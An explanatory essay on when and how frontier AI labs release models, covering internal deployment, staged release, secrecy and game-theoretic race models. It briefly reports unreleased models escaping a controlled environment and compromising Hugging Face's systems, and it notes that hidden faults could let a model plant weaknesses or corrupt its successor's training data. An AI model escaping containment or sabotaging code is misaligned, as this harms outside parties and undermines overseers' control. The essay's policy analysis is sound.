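# Release timing, release order and secrecy in frontier AI development

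## What it means to release an AI model, and what happens before

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models in private. Releasing a model makes it usable by people outside the company. The model can be released as a product such as a chatbot, as an interface that lets other firms' software send it requests, or as a file that anyone can download. Before release, the company can already use the model in its own business, and it decides when outsiders get access and who gets it first. Most rules about frontier AI apply at or around release.

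Suppose a company has finished a model that no outsider has seen. Its own tests found some worrying abilities, and its staff would like outside specialists to examine the model before customers can use it, which takes weeks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most serious risks. The longest recent period of outside access documented in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* was four weeks, for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Meanwhile, a rival may be a month or a week behind, or already ahead without having said so. The company can release the model now, test it first and risk coming second, give it to a few chosen users, or keep it for its own use. The question is whether rules and norms about release can influence that choice when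 the people who write them cannot see the model.

### From training to published weights

Training starts with pre-training. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Post-training then refines the weights for useful work, and developers alternate it with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Deciding when a model is finished is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and a company that wants to spend another month on it can usually find something to work on.

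At this stage only staff can see the model, and perhaps not all of them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. Models known only to a select group within the company are at the fully closed end. A model that nobody uses harms few people. The main danger is theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards and would have no customers or reputation to lose. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights.

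Next comes internal testing, though in practice it overlaps with training. Staff try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A few outsiders may also get access at this stage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was the tester that had GPT-5 for those four weeks. An unreleased model can still harm people outside the company if its isolation fails. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face had never agreed to use these models, and the public could not have examined them.

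Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops that condition, which seems right because a developer can keep using a model to write its own code after releasing the model to customers.

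The version of a model that a company uses internally often differs from the one it sells. According to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, staff may use a "helpful-only" variant that complies with any request, and the company may let the model change experimental code or launch training runs. Only employees see what the model does at this stage. Outsiders can still be harmed later and indirectly, because a model with hidden faults could plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successor, which the public will then use. Internal use can also start before the earlier stages end. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview while it was still in the later stages of development.

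Next, a company may give some outsiders access to the model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and gave it first to a limited set of organizations in a program named Daybreak Access. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get access "in the coming days". Astra is good at finding unknown security flaws, and OpenAI staggered the release so that businesses could first deal with flaws in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

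This is a staged release, in which the developer releases the model in steps, with time to learn in between. The steps can go by group of users or by feature, as with Astra, or by size, as in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. During the early steps, everyone may know that the model exists, but only the chosen users can examine it. The people at risk now include anyone whom one of those users might attack or carelessly expose. Outsiders may also see or use the model because, as Solaiman points out, a company cannot fully monitor whether users share their screens or passwords.

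With general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, and anyone can become the target of someone who misuses it. The company still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for abuse, add a filter overnight, or shut the model off. Outsiders also learn a lot about the model quickly, because researchers, journalists and competitors all start testing it.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model. People can copy it, retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Bengio and colleagues stress that publication cannot be undone, because people who downloaded the weights keep their copies even if the hosting site deletes its own. They also see benefits, above all for researchers and smaller firms that could never afford to train such a model and can now study and adapt it. Many companies never publish the weights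 of their strongest models.

Around the time of release, the company usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests that staff and outsiders ran, and the safeguards. A card can also clarify what a product name refers to. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains that the two are configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5, which has the relevant blocks lifted. Cards are useful, but the company writes them itself, and a model that isn't released may never get one. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a card before internal deployment begins and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

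### When, in what order, and how carefully

A company releasing a model makes three choices, which people treat as one when they talk about "delaying" it. The company chooses a date. It also chooses, or tries to choose, whether to release before or after its rivals and which users get the model first. Finally, it chooses how carefully to check the model before release, which means deciding which tests to run, who runs them, and how good the safeguards have to be.

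Release timing, the amount of testing and the order in which users get access can vary independently. A company can hold a model for two months for marketing reasons and run no extra tests. Another can start testing during training and test thoroughly without changing the release date. A company can also be the first in the industry to release a new ability and still give ordinary users access last.

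Astra is an example of all of them. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which was a decision about care. The release date was September 3, and the Daybreak organizations got access before other users. OpenAI only partly controlled the order among companies, because Anthropic had already made a restricted release of Mythos. Semafor described OpenAI as striving to regain the initiative.

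The choices are easy to confuse because they involve the same weeks, and a rival can release while a company is still testing. Rules still need to treat them separately, because a rule about one can leave the others unregulated. A compulsory test of 20 business days would make every company check more, but it would not settle who goes first. A norm of giving defenders early access governs the order among users, but a company could meet it with a head start of three days. Solaiman thinks substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. By that measure, the "coming days" between Astra's release to its first users and its release to paying customers allowed time for little more than urgent repairs. Withholding the strongest cybersecurity abilities probably improved safety more than the head start did.

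### What a company can keep secret

Secrecy also takes several forms. A company can hide that a model exists, what it can do, how it was made, or how the company uses it internally. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness has many dimensions, each a matter of degree, and that their effects go in different directions.

Bostrom reasoned that if everyone has the method, meaning the code, algorithms and scientific ideas, the race gets tighter and the leader loses the option of pausing. If making a system controllable takes six months of extra work after everything else is ready, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-week lead would fall behind, perhaps to someone less careful. Secrecy about method may therefore protect the time that safety work needs, provided the leader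 uses it for that work.

Bostrom thought that disclosing a model's capabilities would have mixed effects. Outsiders who know what a model can do can prepare for it, and a government can see when to step in, but the same news may also push rivals to work faster. Sharing safety techniques seemed to him plainly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He called his analysis preliminary, and it is based on theory, without measurements of how companies respond to one another's disclosures.

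Secrecy about internal use has become more important since Bostrom wrote. Charnock and colleagues would like companies to disclose, for instance, which tasks a model does inside the company, how long it works without human steering, and what share of the company's computing goes to models in internal use. That would help outsiders judge the danger and the pace of progress. But it carries a risk that Bostrom would recognise. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal work, its competitors may feel they must move theirs too. The proposed remedy is to publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. This seems workable for most of the proposed disclosures, though it depends on companies telling the auditors the truth.

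Hiding a model's existence makes other kinds of secrecy easier, because outsiders don't know to ask about it. Kwon and Casper cite a federal bill introduced in the United States in 2025 that would let regulators demand a company's code, data and weights. Regulators would first have to know which company to investigate.

### Why control settled on release

Release is visible to outsiders. Kwon and Casper point out that it is followed by a stream of signals (user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors), while internal deployment generates none unless the company chooses to disclose something. Release also has a date, so a law can require tests before it and reports after it. A model in internal use may change continuously, with no new version to show when it should be inspected again. Kwon and Casper trace the habit of tying regulation to release to product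 regulation, which is based on the assumptions that development comes first, that the danger comes from outside use, and that duties begin when the product enters the market.

Release is hard to reverse, so it is worth getting right beforehand. Published weights cannot be taken back, though a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Even then, it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. The weights of a hosted model can also leak, which makes its release harder to reverse. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

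Control at release makes good sense for preventing misuse by strangers, because strangers need access. But it may come too late for harm that happens during testing or internal use, as it did at Hugging Face, and it may not cover a model that is never released. Stix and colleagues forecast that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that a growing number would stay there, possibly for as long as they were in use. In 2026 the leading companies were still releasing very capable models. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra describes it as the most capable model the company has ever "broadly deployed", which leaves open the possibility that OpenAI has a stronger model it has not broadly deployed. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that some staff at the two companies already doubt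 that their strongest unreleased models are safe to release.

Companies and lawmakers have begun to set rules that apply before a model is released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, of which nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the threshold it labels Critical, regardless of release plans. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI says it tightened the model's isolation inside the company and encrypted checkpoints, the saved copies from training.

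Laws cover the internal use of AI models unevenly. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify what the companies report. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment as an open question. The US federal bill would have allowed enforcement only after a company released a model to outsiders.

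## Why competition brings releases forward

Most of these rules leave the release date to the company. Without rivals, a company would set the date by comparing the income it loses by waiting with what another month of work would add to the model. Competition means it also has to consider that a rival may release first and win customers who then have little reason to switch. Economists call it preemption when someone acts earlier than they otherwise would because a rival may act first.

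Preemption happens in many industries, and often the only result is a product with more faults, which buyers can complain about. Preemption is more serious with a frontier model if extra time would have made the model safer and most of the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality. A company that ignores externalities tends to release too early even without rivals, and competition makes it release earlier still.

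### An invented example

Suppose two labs have nearly finished similar models. Each must choose whether to release in month 3 or month 6, without knowing the other's choice. All the numbers in this example are invented. A release in month 3 causes an accident with probability 10%, and three more months of testing and repair cut that to 2%. If one lab releases first, it earns 100 and the other earns 40. If they release together, each earns 70. An accident costs society 1,000, and each lab bears 50 of that whichever lab caused it, for instance because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

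If both labs wait, each release has a 2% risk of an accident, so the expected number of accidents is 0.04. Each lab expects to lose 0.04 × 50 = 2, which leaves it with 68. If both release early, the expected number of accidents is 0.2, and each lab expects to lose 10 and keep 60. If only one releases early, the expected number is 0.12 and each lab expects to lose 6, which leaves the early lab with 94 and the late lab with 34.

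| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 68, B gets 68 | A gets 34, B gets 94 |
| **Lab A releases early** | A gets 94, B gets 34 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

A does better by releasing early whether B waits (94 against 68) or also releases early (60 against 34). The same is true for B, so both release in month 3. Each ends up with 60, when each would have had 68 if both had waited. Expected harm to society rises from 40 to 200. The labs' combined income is 140 either way, and they bear only 16 of the extra 160 in harm.

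Releasing early earns a lab 30 more, by turning a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. It also raises the lab's own accident risk by 8 percentage points. Since the lab bears 50 per accident, the extra risk costs it only 4. If it bore 375 per accident, the extra risk would cost 0.08 × 375 = 30, and the two dates would be equally good. Above 375, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A court could get the same effect by making only the lab that caused the accident pay, because A's release date doesn't affect B's accidents. If the labs still bore 50 per accident, waiting would also be better once a lead was worth less than 4 more than a tie.

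The example leaves out what users gain from having the models three months sooner. If that gain were worth more than 160, the early release would be better for society, even after counting the accidents.

### Qi's model of release timing

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyzes what happens when two companies can each choose any release date, as real companies can. Qi calls the paper preliminary and incomplete, and two of its results need correction.

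In the model, quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The harm a release does to the public falls as quality rises, and a perfect AI model does none. The first company to release takes a larger share of the market than the second. A company earns the value of its AI model on the release date times its market share, discounted for the time it waited, regardless of how much harm the release does to the public.

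Qi's illustration gives the first company 70% of the market and discounts income by 10% per unit of time. The time units are abstract and don't translate into weeks. Quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t), or 0.63 after one unit and 0.86 after two. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in income.

A company with a rival can lead now and take 70% of the market, or let the rival lead and release a better model at time 2.40 for the remaining 30%. Very early on, following is worth more because the model is still so poor. At time 0.38, leading and following are both worth about 0.21. If a company planned to lead much later than that, its rival would gain by releasing just before it, so the first release comes at 0.38, when quality is about 0.32. A planner who counted the harm and didn't care which company won would wait until 2.64,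 when quality is 0.93.

Qi has both companies releasing at 0.38, but they would then split the market and earn about 0.15 each, and either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. By these numbers, one company should release first and the other should wait. The first release is still far too early, so the main result holds. Qi also treats clusters of releases, such as the new models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025, as confirmation of the model, but the corrected model doesn't predict clusters.

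Almost all of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from competition, since a company without rivals would wait until 2.40 even if it cared nothing about harm. This result follows from the assumption that a better model is a safer one. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that invents facts, but much less so for a model like Astra, which is dangerous because it is skilled at finding security flaws. For such a model, extra months reduce harm only if the company spends them on safeguards.

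Qi compares four policies, with these results:

| Policy | Release date | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Compulsory wait after the model is finished | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Voluntary commitments that companies keep | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The tax makes companies care about harm but doesn't remove the reward for releasing first. Very unfinished models do the most damage, so the tax recovers 54% of the lost welfare even though it moves the release date less than a fifth of the way. Companies ignore voluntary commitments unless others can see and punish violations. A minimum standard does best because no company can gain by releasing before its model qualifies. But the regulator has to be able to measure quality, and Qi notes that the EU has struggled to agree on technical standards and that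 companies may release sooner in countries without them.

Qi claims that a compulsory wait before release makes things worse. Under this rule, a company must announce that its model is finished, freeze it, and hold it for a fixed time. Qi argues that companies would then race to announce. With a wait of 0.19, they would freeze their models at 0.19 and release them at 0.38, the same time as without the wait but in worse condition.

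According to the algebra, a required fixed wait between announcement and release leaves models exactly as good as they would have been without it, if companies can't change them during the wait. The wait postpones the leader's and the follower's income equally, so leading and following are still worth the same at 0.38. Companies would announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57. The value of the wait then depends on whether anyone uses the time, for example to test the model or repair the software it could attack. Qi accepts that a wait improves quality if companies may keep working on the model.

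Adding companies brings releases forward in this model, because the first company keeps 70% of the market and the followers share the remaining 30%. With a third company and Qi's other numbers unchanged, the first release moves from 0.38 to about 0.17. Qi sees a conflict between safety and competition policy, which usually favours more firms. The effect depends on the first company keeping its 70% however many rivals enter, which seems doubtful.

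### When the harm strikes winner and loser alike

In the invented example, a lab that bears more of the harm has more reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) models a race in which this no longer holds. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy it gets nearly everything if the system is safe, but an unsafe system causes a catastrophe that ruins both countries.

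Write V for the value of the prize, p for the chance that the system is safe, D for what ruin costs each country, and I for the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Leading: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Following: −(1 − p)D

The cost of ruin is the same in both lines and cancels out when a country compares them, so leading is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

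Suppose the prize is 50, the chance of safety is 90%, the cost of ruin is 1,000 and the cost of deploying is 10. Leading is then worth 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, and following is worth −100. Both countries would get zero if neither deployed, but a country that expects the other to deploy will deploy first, because it expects to lose 65 by leading and 100 by following. Doubling the cost of ruin lowers these values to −165 and −200, but leading is still better by 35.

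Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. With these numbers, it runs from about 11 to 122. If the loss from ruin is 2,000, the upper end rises to 233 and the lower end stays the same, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which the race continues even though it is irrational for everyone.

This result depends on the assumption that a player's waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. Tan compares leading with a case in which the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. In the invented example, each lab makes its own release and can cut the risk of that release from 10% to 2% by waiting. An accident from either release harms both labs, but only the risk from its own release affects a lab's choice. If the example instead had a single 10% risk that arose as soon as anyone released in month 3, and the rival was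 certain to release then, the shared harm would give a lab no reason to wait, however large it was.

Which of these is more realistic depends on the harm. Ordinary accidents and misuse involve a particular company's model, and that company can make them less likely. Tan's assumption fits better if the danger is a single irreversible catastrophe and several developers are about to reach it at the same time. Even then, a player would have to believe that its own restraint could not lead the rival to hold back. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND. Their model covers the stage before the race, when players can still choose whether to cooperate, and they find that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable.

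The result also changes if the players think they differ in safety. Suppose a country believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, finishing first reduces the expected loss from 200 to 100, in addition to winning the prize. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason this country has to hurry. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, who each present their own company as the safer one to lead.

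Since shared harm doesn't deter anyone in this model, Tan looks for a penalty that would fall only on the developer who deploys. The liability that makes deployment socially optimal is 2D, the ruin of both players. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe, and nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A deposit smaller than 2D would still discourage some releases. The alternative is to share the prize. With the numbers above, removing the suicide region would require giving the follower about 48% of the prize, and at an equal split nobody has a reason to go first.

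Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, since it would only raise the players' estimate of D. This seems too strong, because a disaster might also persuade a developer that its own system is less likely to work than it had thought, and in Tan's formula that does raise the prize needed to justify deploying.

### ChatGPT and Bard

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. At a staff meeting in December, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

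Google later became less cautious about releases. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former employees and reviewed internal documents for *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2023), which reported that senior leaders had declared a competitive "code red" by December 2022. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that some of the scores Google used to judge whether products were ready for release could be lower than before. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, where the company would normally want 99%. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a proposed "green lane" for shorter reviews at Google and internal memos at Meta that also urged faster approval.

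Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. The same month, Google's chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. In March two Google reviewers tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought it produced false and dangerous statements, according to a New York Times article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public in March, about six weeks after Microsoft presented its chatbot. Managers began to speak of "Bard speed", at which a legal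 review could start and finish within a day, according to Victor's *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*.

This is good evidence that a rival's release can lower a company's standards. Google had the technology both before and after November 2022, its leaders had just given their reasons for caution, and employees described specific changes in the reviews. It is weaker evidence that the public was less safe as a result. Nobody measured how much harm a later release of Bard would have avoided, and some staff told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others at Google thought early release improves a product faster because users find the faults. If they were right, private development time is worth less than its value in the models.

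The sequence only partly fits the formal models. In Qi's model, a company whose rival has already released has nothing left to preempt and should take its time, yet Google hurried after ChatGPT came out. One explanation is that ChatGPT's release left the market unsettled and opened a new contest over search, in which Microsoft and Google were each trying to move first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), discusses this kind of perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no fixed end point. In such a race, the preemption game starts again with each new product.

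Tan's model fits Bard's release less well. Bard's mistakes damaged Google in particular, so the company had its own reason to avoid them, and the second company to release a chatbot could still win a large market. The invented example fits better, because Google released Bard even though it stood to be harmed itself.

### Whether customers reward care

Companies also compete on reliability. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described how this should work. Customers who can judge safety pay more for safer products, an unsafe release damages a company's reputation, and courts can make the company pay for injuries. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years then has good reason to test properly. In December 2022, for example, Google was holding LaMDA back because it feared for its reputation.

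Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares partly to worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors may have been punishing the company for being late as well as for Bard's mistake. The mistake was a reason to delay the launch, but being late was a reason to hurry, and Google launched Bard a month later.

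Askell and colleagues see two gaps in the argument that markets reward safety. Customers often can't tell how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. And a safety failure may hurt someone who isn't a customer. Their example is a brake fault in some Volkswagen cars, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Similarly, a buyer of an AI model has much more reason to care whether it gives correct answers than whether a stranger can use it to attack a hospital. Competition can therefore make models more dependable for their users while doing little for everyone else, unless liability or regulation makes the company pay for harm to others.

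Evidence from science suggests that competition can lead people to put speed ahead of quality even when others can inspect the quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and similar molecules, with objective quality measures for each entry. The structures that looked most promising beforehand drew more competition, and scientists completed them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Research on protein structures differs greatly from the market for AI models, but the study measures both speed and quality, which the reporting on Google does not.

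How much a company gains by being first also matters. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of going first. *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) reported that Google had recovered well three years after ChatGPT's launch. A week later, OpenAI had declared a "code red" over Google's progress, according to Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025). Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) reported that by May 2026 executives at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were describing the race as effectively neck-and-neck, and that the companies were competing on price and speed as well as ability.

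Google probably lost less by coming second than its managers feared in December 2022, though a company without its money and billions of users might not have recovered. But release dates depend on what managers believe at the time, and OpenAI's alarm three years later suggests that managers still expected falling behind to hurt their companies.

Companies sometimes restrict a release instead of rushing it. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (April 2026), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, summarises a TIME article on how leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, because of risks in cybersecurity and biology. In terms of the invented example, the companies may now expect to bear much more than 50 if one of these models causes an accident. Or they may have found that they can announce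 a model first, sell it to a few selected customers, and keep most of the benefit of leading without giving everyone access.

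## Whether it matters which company is ahead and releases first

In the invented example, which lab released first made no difference to the public because both were equally careful. Real companies differ in how much they test their models, how well they guard them and how willing they are to hold one back. If one company is clearly more careful than the rest, the public might be safer with that company in the lead.

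Which company is ahead matters mainly because a lead gives it extra time. As Bostrom argued, a developer that is far enough ahead can do extra safety work and still finish first. A careless developer with the same lead would probably use the time to get further ahead. A careful leader could also use its model to find and fix security flaws before a less careful company's customers can exploit them.

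The first release of a new ability also sets expectations. The company decides who may use the ability, which requests to block and what to publish about the risks. Customers, regulators and rivals can then compare later releases with those choices. For example, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos may have influenced OpenAI's staged release of Astra a few months later. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, given what Astra can do, but caution would have been harder to justify to customers if Anthropic had already been selling the same abilities to everyone.

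### Who counts as careful

Every developer can believe that it is the careful one. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to make the field safer, but each group also added a competitor to it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google in 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, whose stated purpose was safety.

One of these companies may be right that it is the most careful, but its belief is weak evidence, because its managers know their own precautions better than their rivals' and have a lot of money at stake. As in Tan's model, two companies that each think their own system is safer will both hurry.

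No neutral body decides which company is the most careful, and no rule would let that company release first. Ranking companies would also be difficult, because a company can be careful in one way and careless in another. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's promises to the public, gives an example from a single summer. OpenAI paused some of its training when Astra approached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but it had not been running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on the tests during which its models attacked Hugging Face.

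A careful leader can also make its rivals go faster. Suppose a careless company would reach some dangerous ability in 2030, with a 10% risk of disaster, and a careful company would run half the careless company's risk at any given date. Competition from the careful company brings the date forward to 2028, when people know less about safety and the careless company would run a 20% risk. The careful company gets there first, with a 10% risk, the same as the careless company would have run in 2030. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the argument for a careful leader holds only if its care reduces the risk by more than the extra competition increases it.

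### Fudenberg and Koh's model

Even a careful company might not slow down when it is ahead if it expects a rival to catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when a company that cares only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so racing for one unit of time adds one unit of capability. The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can currently cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always rises faster than the threshold.

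A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and then it can happen at any moment. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, stays level or rises as the frontier gets further above the threshold. A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, the danger lasts until safety catches up and the existing models are no longer above the threshold.

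Before any disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit by more than equal progress by its rival lowers it, so both firms earn more if they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always race. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed g if they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it. They also race if they are far above it, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous.

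A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time.

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Firms can't stay on the threshold |
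| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, the growth is worth the risk, and a firm would leave the threshold whatever its rival did. The upper cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down alone gives up growth while its rival keeps growing. If the hazard is above that cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

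One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With these values, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If two firms are tied at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each, measured against current profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(2 + effective hazard). When the effective hazard is 0.3, racing is worth 0.43, so they race. When it is 0.9, racing is worth 0.345, so both would be better off pacing, but they may still race.

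Suppose one firm is on the threshold and leads by 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing immediately is worth 0.345. The leader should therefore slow down if it expects the rival to do the same, and race otherwise.

This qualifies the idea that a lead gives a company time. A leader on the threshold can gain a safe period equal to its lead divided by (1 − g), but what happens afterwards depends on the follower. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a leader that also counted the harm to the public would slow down at lower hazards. Against a rival that always races, even that leader could only postpone the danger or lose the lead.

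Unlike in Tan's model, greater danger encourages restraint here, because the leader's speed affects the hazard. Faster safety progress and greater patience among firms also favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Firms can also base their behaviour on what has happened before. For instance, each could pace until either one races, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, and the firms can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing together. Very patient firms facing a constant hazard between the cutoffs can earn even more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. This exposes the public to a danger that pacing would avoid, so cooperation between companies doesn't guarantee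 safety.

The model's biggest simplification is that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, and one company may think it is still below the threshold when the other thinks both should have paused. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader can wait for safety research but can't speed it up. The model therefore omits one of the main reasons for wanting a careful company to be ahead.

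### What hidden capabilities change

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a model stays secret for a fixed lag before its release, during which it earns nothing and endangers nobody. A firm that breaks the pattern can now race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival may respond by racing too, but it never catches up.

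If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag, as it did without one. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. In between, provided the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the danger is large enough for both firms to want to pace, but not much larger.

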